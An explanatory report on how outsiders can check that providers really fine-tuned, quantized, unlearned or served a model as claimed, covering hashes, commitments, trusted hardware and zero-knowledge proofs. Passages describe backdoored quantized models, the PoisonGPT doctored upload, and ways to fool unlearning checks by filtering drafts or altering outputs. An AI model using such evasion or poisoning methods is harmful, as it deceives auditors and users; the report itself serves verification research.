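# Verifying that fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions were run as claimed without revealing confidential models or data

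## What does it mean to prove that a model operation was run as claimed?

Companies that offer large language models usually keep the models' inner workings secret, and often the training data too. A customer or regulator who wants to know how a company produced a particular model or answer has little evidence beyond the company's own account. Researchers have been trying to provide evidence that outsiders can check without revealing the confidential information.

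A firm may pay a provider for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the firm's own examples. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, names a base model, and receives the name of a new model and a job record. The guide's sample record shows the status "succeeded", ten passes over the data, 1,700 trained tokens (words or pieces of words) and about fifteen minutes between start and finish. The customer can send prompts to the new model but never sees the model itself, and every figure in the record comes from the provider. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing such jobs, notes that a dishonest provider might skip some of the training, change the settings or submit invented training records. Testing the new model may not reveal skipped training, since a model can answer well after half the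 training the customer paid for. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that even an honest provider cannot show that it did the work, because it cannot hand over a proprietary model.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, on 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned before, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other hosts, including Microsoft, document similar services.

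Someone who wants to run a model on a home computer downloads a compressed version, usually made by a third party, because the full model is too big. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature covers the original model, not the compressed file. They examined 198 popular collections of such files in August 2026, and none recorded the software environment, which an outsider would have to know or guess to repeat the compression exactly. Many of the original models are public, so secrecy is often not what prevents outsiders from checking the compression.

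A user who gets an answer from a hosted model may also have to show an auditor later that this model produced it. A screenshot can't prove this. The provider may have secretly substituted a cheaper model or may later deny giving the answer, or the user may have made it up.

### Models and what people do to them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict the next token. *Training* sets the weights. A program feeds text to the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure, but it starts from weights that have already been trained and uses a smaller, more specific dataset.

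Because changing all the weights is expensive, providers often freeze them and train a small add-on, called an *adapter*. One widely used kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. A matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices: B, with 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. Microsoft describes LoRA as approximating the original high-rank matrix with a lower-rank one, which is a little misleading because only the change, BA, has low rank, and the model still uses all of W.

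*Quantization* shrinks a finished model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for instance four instead of sixteen. The format that Liu and Tsai studied divides the weights into blocks and stores one scale per block and one short whole-number code per weight. Multiplying the scale by the code approximately recovers the weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 is stored as the code 7 and recovered as 0.14. Choosing good scales takes a small search, which can use *calibration data*, text run through the model beforehand to find out which weights matter most. Quantization therefore has several inputs besides the original weights, and changing any of them can change the resulting file.

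In a *chat*, the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the surrounding software gives it the *session history*, meaning the earlier prompts and answers, with each new prompt. The tenth answer therefore depends on the nine earlier exchanges, and evidence that covers only the tenth prompt leaves out most of the input.

### The parties and their secrets

The *prover* is whoever ran the operation and wants to be believed, usually the model's owner or host. The *verifier* checks the evidence, and may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a framework for producing such evidence about large language models, adds an *initiator*, who requests the run and passes the evidence on. A firm that orders fine-tuning and checks the result is both initiator and verifier. But a hospital might order the job and present the evidence a year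 later to a regulator who had no part in it, and the regulator must then be able to check the evidence without any live exchange with the prover. The *trusted authority* supplies reference values that the verifier cannot work out alone, such as the hash (a kind of fingerprint) of an approved dataset or of a chip's firmware.

The prover typically wants to hide the weights, and often the training data. The initiator's examples and prompts may also be confidential. For example, a regulator checking the hospital's model should not see patient records. Verifiers have less to protect, but one that plans to check only random samples of a job must keep its choice secret until the prover can no longer alter the records. A verifier may also try to learn more than the check requires. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) assumes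 a buyer who follows the rules of the check but may use it to learn extra details about the training data.

### Hashes, signatures, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

The most obvious check is to repeat the operation and compare the results, but this requires all the inputs. A prover cannot hand over confidential inputs, so verification has to rely on other tools.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits however long the file is. Changing one weight among eight billion gives a completely different hash, and nobody can compute the file back from it. By publishing the hash of a secret model, a prover ties itself to that model without showing it. (Data that an outsider could guess need a stronger tool, a *commitment*, because the outsider can hash every guess and compare.)

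A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It shows who vouches for a file, but not how the file was made. Liu and Tsai note that a cheating quantizer can validly sign a file that contains a hidden backdoor.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. It can sign an *attestation*, a report that identifies the program by its hash and includes fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan suggests thinking of an attestation as a certificate that something came from software with a certain hash. A verifier who knows what that software does can then infer how the output was produced. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer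 instead of the model's owner, which is an improvement only if the manufacturer is trustworthy.

A *zero-knowledge proof* needs no special hardware. The prover rewrites the computation as a large system of equations and produces a piece of data that passes a mathematical test. A prover without secret values that solve the equations has practically no chance of passing. The verifier runs the test and learns nothing about the secret values except that they solve the equations. With the model's weights as the secret values, a provider could prove that an answer came from the model it had committed to. But the method is slow. Asokan cites systems from 2024 that take roughly 13 minutes for one inference (one run of the model on an input) with a language model, and roughly 15 minutes for one training step.

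### From exact configurations to properties

The idea of proving properties comes from an argument about personal computers. In the early 2000s the Trusted Computing Group, an industry alliance, specified a tamper-resistant chip that records what starts on a machine. When the machine powers on, a small hardware component hashes the first software to run and stores the result in the chip. That software can hash the next piece before loading it, and so on up to the operating system. The chip then signs this chain of hashes, called the machine's *configuration*, so that a remote party, such as a bank or a seller of digital films, can decide whether to deal with the machine.

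In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble objected that a remote party, such as a bank, wants to know whether a machine has some *property*, for example that it strictly separates running programs from one another, and rarely cares about the configuration itself. To judge configurations, the remote party would have to examine every operating system at every patch level. In practice it would approve a few mainstream ones and shut out Linux users. A security update also changes the hashes, so data locked to the old configuration become unreadable even though the machine is now safer. And an exact inventory of someone's software helps attackers.

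Sadeghi and Stüble's remedy was a trusted third party that examines configurations and certifies those that have the property. The machine then shows that its configuration is among the certified ones. They sketched how a zero-knowledge proof could do this without revealing which one, and they wanted to let the third party keep its list secret, so that a bank could not reject a property merely because the list included an operating system it disliked. They conceded that deriving properties from a configuration automatically was difficult, if not impossible. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the third party's judgement, and on its withdrawing certificates when someone finds a bug.

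The difference between the two kinds of check is even sharper for models. An exact check compares a hash with a value that the verifier already knows. No such value exists for a freshly fine-tuned model, and the verifier can learn almost nothing from its hash alone. A property check establishes whether the weights with this hash came from a named procedure applied to a base model and a dataset with certain other hashes, which may well be known. Many different models can pass, so the provider can retrain every week without asking anyone to approve the new weights. The verifier must still recognise the exact hash of the program that took the measurements, and the attestation is worth very little if the verifier does not know what that program does.

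Developers already publish such claims in *model cards*, short documents describing a model's training data, accuracy and limits, but readers have to take them on trust. Duddu's *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware* gives the example of PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security uploaded a doctored language model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

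Duddu and colleagues applied the 2004 idea to machine learning in 2023, prompted by draft laws that would require developers to show that their training data represent the population. In one of their experiments, the prover had to demonstrate the share of female patients in a set of hand X-rays without showing the images. In their first method, which is statistical, the verifier trains many models of its own on data with different shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from the first layer of the prover's model. This takes fairly little computation but makes mistakes, and it keeps only the data confidential, because the verifier sees the model's weights. In the cryptographic alternative, every number is split into two random-looking parts, which are sent to two servers that must not collude. Together the servers compute the share and train the model from scratch, which takes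 a great deal of computation. The compromise was to run the statistical test on every prover and use the cryptographic method only for appeals and spot checks.

Trusted hardware offered a way to avoid both the errors and the heavy computation. *ML Property Attestation using TEEs*, a 2024 poster by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, describes training a small image classifier inside an *enclave*, a protected region of an Intel processor. Starting the enclave took about 36 seconds, training took 514 seconds, and producing the attestation took about five milliseconds. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) expands this approach into a framework. One enclave trains a model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the settings and the resulting model together. Other enclaves sign attestations for the make-up of a dataset, an accuracy score, or a single answer together with the question and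 the model that produced it. Because the same model hash appears in several attestations, a verifier can link them to check that an answer came from a particular model, trained on a dataset with a particular make-up. No computation can establish where the dataset originally came from, so Laminator relies on certificates from outside organisations for that.

Laminator adds at most 0.32% to training time, according to Asokan, but the models tested were tiny. The largest had 14.7 million weights, while Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has more than 500 times as many. Laminator also runs the whole computation inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Language models need graphics processors (GPUs) to run at a practical speed, and their training data can exceed 800 gigabytes. Data sets that large stay on an unprotected disk while the program reads records in random order,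 so a dishonest host could swap a record after it is hashed and before it is used.

PAL*M, published in January 2026, was the first framework of this kind for large generative models, and it includes the GPU in the protected area. Besides dealing with speed and size, Chantasantitam and colleagues had to decide what a prover should state about adapters, quantized versions and conversations, which Laminator's classifiers did not have.

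## Which operations can be given a statement that someone else can check?

The claim that a provider fine-tuned its model on a hospital's records is too vague to check because it doesn't specify the base model, the version of the records, the settings or the output file. Chantasantitam and colleagues replace such claims with *property statements*. A property statement names an operation, such as fine-tuning, and lists its inputs and outputs. The property is an expression that relates them, for instance that the new model resulted from running a given program on a given base model and dataset. The statement also specifies the measurements, mostly hashes, that represent the inputs and outputs in the evidence.

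The form of the statement does not depend on trusted hardware. Jin and colleagues let fine-tuning run at full speed on ordinary hardware and recompute it afterwards inside an enclave. A zero-knowledge prover could instead show that the same relation holds. The choice of evidence affects how much computation is needed and whom the verifier has to trust, but the statement determines what a successful check establishes.

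### Data, training and test scores

PAL\*M has six statements about datasets and models, plus one for a single answer and one for a chat. In the table, "settings" means a configuration file with values such as the learning rate. If a GPU was used, the evidence also includes the GPU's signed report.

| Operation | Statement | Measurements in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | processed dataset = PreProc(dataset) | Hashes of both datasets |
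| Attribute distribution | distribution = Dist(dataset) | Hashes of the distribution and the dataset |
| Measurement binding | Two hashes of different kinds came from the same dataset | One hash computed over both |
| Training | model = Train(dataset, settings, architecture, tokenizer) | Hashes of all five |
| Weight optimization | new model = Opt(model, tokenizer, settings, and optionally an adapter and a dataset) | Hashes of all of these and of the name of Opt |
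| Evaluation | score ← Eval(model, tokenizer, test dataset) | Hashes of all four |

*Preprocessing* turns raw text into input for a training program. For example, Chantasantitam and colleagues split a collection of novels into tokens and joined them into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Preprocessing can also drop or shorten records, so the verifier needs to know what PreProc does. The definition doesn't include settings among the inputs, so a filter's threshold would have to be part of the program, whose hash the verifier checks separately.

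An *attribute distribution* is a summary of a dataset, such as the share of women or the spread of word lengths. Duddu and colleagues also allow joint summaries, such as the make-up of records with a certain label. These can matter more than the overall figures, since half the people in an income dataset may be women even though nearly everyone labelled "high income" is a man. A prover who chooses the summary can choose a flattering one. ZkAudit, a zero-knowledge system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), avoids this by having the provider first commit to its dataset and weights and prove that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later ask for any function of the dataset or weights, and the provider has to prove that it computed the function correctly.

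The *training* statement covers a model trained from scratch. The phrase "proof of training" is ambiguous, because in some systems it refers to a quite different statement. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the public part of the statement is an architecture, a training objective, some test sequences, a commitment to the weights and a claimed value. The proof shows that the committed weights reach that value on those sequences. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) say in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the computation needed doesn't grow with the number of training steps, which makes sense because the proof covers none of them. In PAL\*M's terms this is an evaluation, and a prover who had stolen the weights could pass it.

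*Evaluation* ties a score to a model and a test set. The score can be the share of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 fields, or a measure of translation quality. Duddu and colleagues define two more scores for classifiers. The fairness score is the difference in how often the model gives a certain prediction to each of two groups. The robustness score is the model's accuracy on test inputs that the enclave has altered within a fixed limit. Because the enclave makes the alterations itself, the prover can't substitute easy examples.

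### One formula for fine-tuning, adapters, pruning and quantization

The weight-optimization definition does the most work, since it covers nearly everything people do to a finished model. In full, it reads:

- **Inputs:** a model M, its tokenizer, settings T, the name of an optimization type and, optionally, an adapter and a dataset.
- **Output:** a new model, M_opt.
- **Property:** Opt is the function listed under that name in a known set of optimization functions, and M_opt = Opt(M, tokenizer, T, [adapter, dataset]).
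- **Measurements:** hashes of M_opt, M, the tokenizer, T and the name, and where applicable the GPU's report and hashes of the adapter and the dataset.

Square brackets mark optional inputs. For ordinary fine-tuning, Opt is a training program and the dataset is one of its inputs. For quantization, Opt is a rounding program. For pruning, it is a program that selects weights that contribute little and sets them to zero. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the definition on LoRA fine-tuning of three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, and on quantization of the largest. They name pruning as an example but did not test it.

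Suppose a provider trains a rank-16 LoRA adapter on its secret model with a hospital's secret records, and a regulator is the verifier. The regulator receives:

1. the hash of the new model;
2. the hash of the provider's base model;
3. the hash of the tokenizer;
4. the hash of the settings, including the rank, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data;
5. the hash of the name "LoRA fine-tuning", or whatever the list calls it;
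6. the hash of the hospital's dataset;
7. the hash of the starting adapter, if the provider continued training an existing one;
8. the GPU's signed report on its firmware and configuration.

The attestation also includes the requested operation, the hash of the software that ran, and a value, such as a timestamp, that ties the evidence to a particular request.

The regulator can recompute the fifth hash from the published list, and the third if the tokenizer is public. For the secret files, the regulator needs hashes from someone else to compare. For example, the hospital's ethics board might have recorded the dataset's hash, or an earlier evaluation might include the base model's hash. Without such a match, the regulator learns only that someone used LoRA to fine-tune some model on some dataset.

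The definition is also a little unclear about what counts as the new model. After a LoRA run, the provider can keep the small matrices A and B (the adapter) as a separate file, or add their product BA to the base model's weights and save a full-size model. Whoever writes the measuring program has to choose which of these it hashes. If it hashes only the adapter, a later claim about the fine-tuned model's behaviour also needs the base model's hash.

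### Vague names, missing inputs and random seeds

The name of an operation doesn't guarantee what its code does. Suppose the function listed as "fine-tuning" accepts a settings file containing the address of a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and loads whatever is stored there. The prover could then produce any model, and the formula would still hold. So the verifier has to read the code or rely on someone who has. Duddu and colleagues give this job to an *endorser*, who certifies which claims a given enclave may produce. In their prototype, the verifier's software has a fixed table that links each enclave's hash to a template of permitted claims, and it rejects anything that does not match.

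Providers have a reason to prefer vague names, since the training procedure is often a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training can hide the data and the model but not the procedure, which is written into the public proof or the program that checks it. A provider could publish only a hash of the procedure, but a verifier who did not recognise the hash would learn only that the provider had followed some fixed procedure.

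A precise name helps only if the check covers it. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) show this for reward models, which score a language model's answers. They took an ordinary proof that a model had computed a score, packaged it with details such as the request, the model version and the numerical configuration, and then swapped these details in six different ways. The proof remained valid every time because the check did not include the details. When they made the details part of the statement, the check rejected all six kinds of swap.

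Optional inputs create a similar gap. If the evidence contains no dataset hash, either the run used no dataset or the program failed to measure one. Chantasantitam and colleagues list no dataset for their quantization test, although AWQ, which they used, normally relies on calibration data. A verifier can rule out an unmeasured dataset only if it knows that the program cannot open a file without measuring it. Laminator's enclave can open only the files in its configuration, but the configuration may also mark files as "allowed", and the enclave reads those without checking their integrity. Requiring an explicit entry for "no dataset" and forbidding unmeasured files would be safer.

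PAL\*M's order-independent hash for large datasets assumes that the program reads every record exactly once. For runs that use only some records, PAL\*M suggests a hash tree, which lets a program check individual records against one overall hash.

Most training is random. The program shuffles the records, and LoRA usually starts with random numbers in one of its two matrices. PAL\*M nevertheless puts an equals sign in its training and optimization statements, as if the same inputs always gave the same model. Laminator's general template allows for a "possibly probabilistic" procedure, which fits better. This hardly matters with trusted hardware, since the attestation reports the output of one particular run and nobody has to reproduce it. Other methods need the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*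 (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) states that existing zero-knowledge protocols prove the whole iterative process starting from the data and a random seed.

A true statement about a run that involves randomness can still mislead, because a provider could fine-tune twenty times with different seeds, keep the model with the best test score and present valid evidence for that run alone. Chantasantitam and colleagues recognise this problem for single answers and propose that the verifier publish challenge values that expire. For fine-tuning, the provider could include the seed in the settings and let the verifier choose it, but the run could then start only after the provider received the seed.

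### Reinforcement learning, merging and distillation

The weight-optimization formula takes one full model and one adapter, but several common operations involve more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The run therefore needs at least two models, and it produces much of its own training data. It would be better to define this operation with the reward model as a separate input. A provider could also use the existing formula by listing the reward model's hash in the settings and having the program check the file against it, but the verifier would then have to study the code to find out that a reward model was involved.

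Liao and colleagues supply one component, a proof that a committed reward model gave a certain score in response to a certain request. The proof does not cover the conversion of text to numbers, which other software does first. It applies to a version of the reward model that uses simplified arithmetic. This version agreed with the original about which of two answers was better in 93.5–99% of cases. Liao and colleagues do not claim that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. Producing the proof for one score took 50 to 206 seconds. At 50 seconds each, proofs for 100,000 scores would take about 58 days on one machine working in sequence, and they would still not show that the training program used the scores correctly. Xia and colleagues list nine representative zero-knowledge systems in their November 2026 review, and none covers a whole reinforcement-learning run.

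*Merging* combines the weights of several models without further training. *MergePrint* (2024) gives the general form as a function of a base model and N models that people fine-tuned from it. One version is a weighted average:

merged = base + α₁(model₁ − base) + … + α_N(model_N − base), where the coefficients α add up to 1.

PAL\*M has no definition for merging, but one would be easy to write. The inputs would be a list of models and their coefficients, and the arithmetic involves no randomness or training data. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 and 0.10 in two fine-tuned models. Adding the two differences from the base, multiplied by coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, gives 0.20 + 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.25. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the base cancels out, leaving 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25. A statement could therefore truthfully list a respected base model as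 an input even though any other base would have given the same result.

For models with public weights, some checks are possible without the prover's help. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares small samples of a model's weights with samples from known models. In a test, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models that descended from one of 8 candidates. Most merging methods are nearly linear, so when models are merged, their samples combine in the same way as their full weights. Such a tool is useful because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. But the test was small, and the method needs access to the weights, so an outsider can't use it to check a secret model. It also infers ancestry from similarity, which does not prove that anyone ran a particular merge.

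*Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher generates a file of answers before the student trains on it, two existing kinds of statement suffice, one for the teacher's answers and one for the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning statement alone would not reveal that a teacher was involved, because it treats the file like any other dataset. In some forms of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which the program computes during training. These forms require a definition with two models, much as reinforcement learning does.

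### Unlearning

When a person asks a provider to delete their data, the provider may try to remove the data's influence from a trained model, which is called *unlearning*. The provider can easily make a checkable statement that it ran a named unlearning program on a certain model and certain records. The weight-optimization formula covers this statement if the dataset slot can hold both the records to forget and any records to keep. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), which deals with models that several parties train together without pooling their data, suggests a zero-knowledge proof of a statement of this kind, that the parties computed their updates with the chosen algorithm.

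Running the unlearning program does not guarantee that the model now behaves as if it had never seen the data, which is what the person who asked for deletion cares about. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that the provider offer a statistic as evidence. For each token of an answer, the provider subtracts the token's log-probability under the unlearned model from its log-probability under the original model, then averages these differences over the answer. A large average gap for the deleted records and almost none for the others suggests that the unlearning affected the right records.

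But their method shows how little such a statistic can prove. When an unlearning method produced too small a gap, they trained the model further to increase the gap directly, aiming for a value of 6, at which a typical token becomes about 400 times less likely. To keep outsiders from noticing the change, they then drafted answers with the original model and discarded any draft with too large a gap. The provider therefore keeps using the model that learned the data and filters its drafts. An enclave could attest that the provider had computed the statistic correctly, even though the weights in use would still contain whatever they had learned from the deleted records.

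Checking a model's answers is not a reliable way to verify unlearning either. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that changes a model's responses but not its internal representations. The attack fooled output-based checks about 97% of the time. The paper's own check compares the internal activity of the original and unlearned models, and it rejected more than 99% of these attacks. This check requires access to both models' internals, but an enclave could perform the comparison and sign the result, which would be an evaluation with two models. The result would still be statistical evidence about forgetting.

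Retraining without the deleted records avoids most of these difficulties, because the claim is then about which data the program read. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) lets a verifier ask whether a training run used a particular piece of text, and can certify that it did not. The check relies on hashes of the text, so it would miss a paraphrase elsewhere in the data.

### Runs on many machines

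Large training runs use many machines, which process different records or hold different parts of the model and exchange results as they train. With PAL\*M, each machine could attest to its share of the data. Multiplying the order-independent hashes of these shares gives the hash of the whole dataset, so the verifier could confirm that no records were missing. This would not show whether the machines combined their results correctly, or what would happen if one of them were corrupt. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

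Liu and Sharma's system, published eight months later, partly fills the gap. At every update, it records a hash of the data and a compact sketch of the weights, so that each update has to begin where the previous one ended. It then repeats a random sample of the updates, 1% in the tests, and compares the results. In tests with models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected nearly all data tampering on the scale known to poison a model. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% when a 2-billion-weight model was split across GPUs. It works for any self-contained update function, so it isn't tied to one training algorithm.

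It is much less suitable for the hospital's LoRA run, because the verifier must have the complete initial state of the training. The provider loses little by disclosing this state if training starts from random numbers, but if it starts from a proprietary model, the initial state is what the provider wants to hide. The fast version also depends on the trainer being unable to forge or copy the behaviour of a deliberately obscured program on its own machine, which is a weaker foundation than a cryptographic proof.

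### Claims that need a certificate

A program cannot establish whether patients consented to the use of their records or a publisher licensed its articles, because consent and licensing happen outside the computer. It can count the records whose consent field contains "yes", and an attribute-distribution statement can cover that count, but the entries may still be false. Someone who has investigated the consent or license has to vouch for it, as Laminator's outside certifiers do for a dataset's origin.

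The certificate must apply to the data that the provider used. If the ethics board signs the hash of the hospital's raw records and the provider trains on a preprocessed version, the two hashes will differ, and the regulator needs a preprocessing statement to connect them. If the board used an ordinary hash and the training run used an order-independent one, the regulator also needs the measurement-binding statement from the table.

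A provider can prove a good deal about its training data once someone has established the facts outside the computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) requires the prover to commit to a policy that sets which data are admissible and how much may come from each source. The proof fails if the run used an inadmissible record or exceeded a quota, and the verifier does not see the records. A rights organisation could certify which sources are licensed, and the proof would show that the provider used only those sources. *ZKPROV* (2025) makes checking the certificate part of the proof. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that the signature is valid under the authority's public key, without revealing the dataset's contents.

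## What must the verifier not learn, and what does the evidence reveal anyway?

A single fine-tuning job or chat can involve secrets from several parties, and each party may want to hide its own secrets from different people. The table shows the usual arrangement. A *system prompt* is the set of instructions that a business puts before every conversation with its chatbot.

| Information | Who usually wants to hide it | From whom |
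|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The provider, unless the weights are public | Customers, auditors, competitors |
| Adapter | The provider, or the customer who paid for it | Other customers, auditors, competitors |
| Training data | The customer, or the provider if it used its own data | Regulators, other customers, sometimes the provider |
| Settings | Whoever designed the training recipe | Competitors, auditors |
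| System prompt | The business that runs the chatbot | Users, auditors |
| User prompts | The user | Auditors, other users, sometimes the provider |
| Answers | The user | Auditors, other users, sometimes the provider |

### The secret-holder changes with the case

In the service that Jin and colleagues consider, the client supplies the training data and settings, so the provider sees both. The provider hides the weights and publishes a hash of the base model as an agreed starting point. The training data need no protection if the client checks the evidence itself, but they do need it if the client is a hospital that later passes the evidence to a regulator. For a compressed version of a public model, the calibration data may be the only secret.

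The hospital may also want to hide its records from the provider. A zero-knowledge proof addressed to the hospital doesn't do this, because the provider needs the records both to train the model and to construct the proof. In VeriLoRA, a zero-knowledge system for LoRA fine-tuning, the prover runs the training itself, and the proof hides the data only from the verifier. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the system under its earlier name in *zkLoRA*.

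Trusted hardware can hide data from the provider, but only if the data arrive encrypted. In PAL\*M, the untrusted part of the host receives the request and saves the inputs to disk before the protected virtual machine reads them. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe no step in which the hospital encrypts its records for that machine. The hospital could first check an attestation of the machine, then encrypt the records so that only that machine can decrypt them. It would also have to know that the program inside never writes the records out.

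If a client samples parts of a job while training is still running, the provider can watch when the trusted hardware starts up and work out which parts the client tends to check, which is meant to be secret. Jin and colleagues therefore prefer sampling after the provider has submitted all its hashes.

### Guessing the data behind a hash

PAL\*M's evidence contains separate, plain hashes of the settings, the test score, the prompt, the answer and the session history. If an output is confidential, the prover can withhold it and send only the hash. This hides a secret 15-gigabyte file of weights well, because nobody can guess the whole file, but it is poor protection for anything short or predictable.

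Suppose a doctor asks a hosted model whether a patient's notes suggest cancer, and tells it to reply only "yes" or "no". An insurer receives the evidence, which should show only that an approved model gave some answer. The insurer hashes "yes" and "no" and checks whether either result matches the evidence. If neither does, it tries versions with a capital letter or a full stop. It can work out the prompt in the same way if the clinic always uses the same question and the insurer has a list of 50,000 possible patients, because hashing every version takes a fraction of a second. It can also work out a secret test score, since a percentage with two decimal places has only 10,001 possible values.

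A settings file takes more work to guess. With 20 plausible learning rates, 8 ranks, 10 numbers of passes and 10 batch sizes, there are 16,000 combinations. If the file also contains a 32-bit random seed, there are about 69 trillion. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in 19 hours, if the verifier knows the exact layout of the file.

Size protects a file only if the file is secret in the first place. A verifier who suspects that a provider trained on a well-known public dataset can download it, hash it and compare. The same test reveals whether a supposedly proprietary base model is an unmodified copy of a public one. (Customers may be glad of that.)

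The order-independent hash that PAL\*M uses for large datasets has a further weakness. It turns each record, together with its position, into a large number and multiplies these numbers modulo a prime. Suppose a hospital appends one patient to a dataset of 10,000 and publishes the hash before and after:

hash(10,001 records) ÷ hash(10,000 records) = number for the new record

The verifier can do this division and then test guesses about only the new patient's record. With an ordinary hash of the whole file, it would need to know the other 10,000 records before it could test a guess.

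### Adding a random value

The standard repair is to hash the data together with a long random value. Instead of H(answer), the prover publishes

c = H(r ‖ answer),

where r consists of, say, 256 random bits and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The insurer can still guess "yes", but it can't test the guess without r. If the doctor later wants a court to see the answer, she sends the court both r and the answer, and the court recomputes c. The result is a commitment, and it has two properties. It is *hiding*, because c gives away nothing useful about the answer, and *binding*, because nobody can later find a different answer and random value that produce the same c.

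The random value r must be secret. PAL\*M already puts a challenge value into each piece of evidence to show that the evidence is fresh, but this doesn't prevent guessing, since the verifier knows the challenge and the hashes don't include it. Hashing a long secret text along with the data can have the same effect as r. For example, a short question would be hard to guess from a hash that also covers a confidential system prompt. PAL\*M loses most of this benefit in chats because it hashes the latest prompt and answer separately as well as the whole history.

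A commitment doesn't match any public reference value, so a regulator can't compare c with the ordinary hash that an ethics board recorded for a dataset. The hospital could show the data and r to the board and ask it to sign c, but then the board has to take part in every deal. Alternatively, the enclave could compute the ordinary hash privately, look it up in a list of approved datasets, and report only c and the fact that it found a match. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the same thing. How much this hides depends on the list, since a list with only one entry tells the regulator which dataset was used.

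Equal hashes also link separate deals. If a provider fine-tunes the same secret model for two rival banks, the same base-model hash appears in both sets of evidence. Banks that compare their evidence learn that they share a supplier's model, and each can see when the provider replaces it. Including a fresh random value in each hash prevents this, but verifiers rely on equal hashes to connect an answer to the training run that produced the model. The provider could instead use one commitment throughout a deal and a new one for the next customer.

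### What PAL\*M's secrecy proofs assume

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a simplified mathematical description of it. Besides proofs about the integrity of the evidence, they proved three lemmas about secrecy. One shows that an adversary never learns the secret keys. The other two show that it never learns an output marked as private, whether the dataset was in protected memory or on disk.

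None of the three covers the input model or the training data. In the formal description, the operation and its inputs arrive through a channel that the adversary controls, so the adversary can know them. Someone who has both the model and the prompt can usually run the model and get the answer, so the lemmas about private outputs can hold only if the adversary in the description cannot carry out the operation itself. The description presumably contains that restriction, although the paper doesn't discuss it. In practice, keeping an answer private also depends on keeping the weights or the prompt secret, which the lemmas do not establish.

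The lemmas can't detect guessing either, because the formal description treats every private answer as something the adversary could never have guessed. Tamarin treats the hash of an answer as a symbol, with no rule that leads back to the answer, and searches for any sequence of permitted steps by which the adversary could construct the answer. This test suits a 256-bit key but not a yes-or-no answer, because the adversary already knows both words and only needs to find out which one the model gave.

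Tamarin can also check whether an adversary could tell two versions of a protocol apart. If one version returned "yes" and the other "no", plain hashes would fail this check, because an adversary could hash both words and see which matched the published hash, but a hiding commitment should pass.

### What zero knowledge promises

The formal definition of zero knowledge relies on an imaginary program called a *simulator*. The simulator receives the public statement but none of the secrets, and has to produce a fake record of everything the verifier would see during a real proof. A proof system is zero-knowledge if some efficient simulator does this so well that no efficient test can tell its fakes from real records. In symbols, for every such test D,

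|Pr[D(real record) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated record) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that quickly becomes tiny as the security level λ rises. If the verifier could have produced an equally good record alone, the real one taught it nothing about the secrets beyond the truth of the statement.

A cheating prover can't use the simulator to forge proofs, because in a typical scheme a real prover has to commit to its values before it receives a random challenge. The simulator can pick the challenge first and then invent values that fit.

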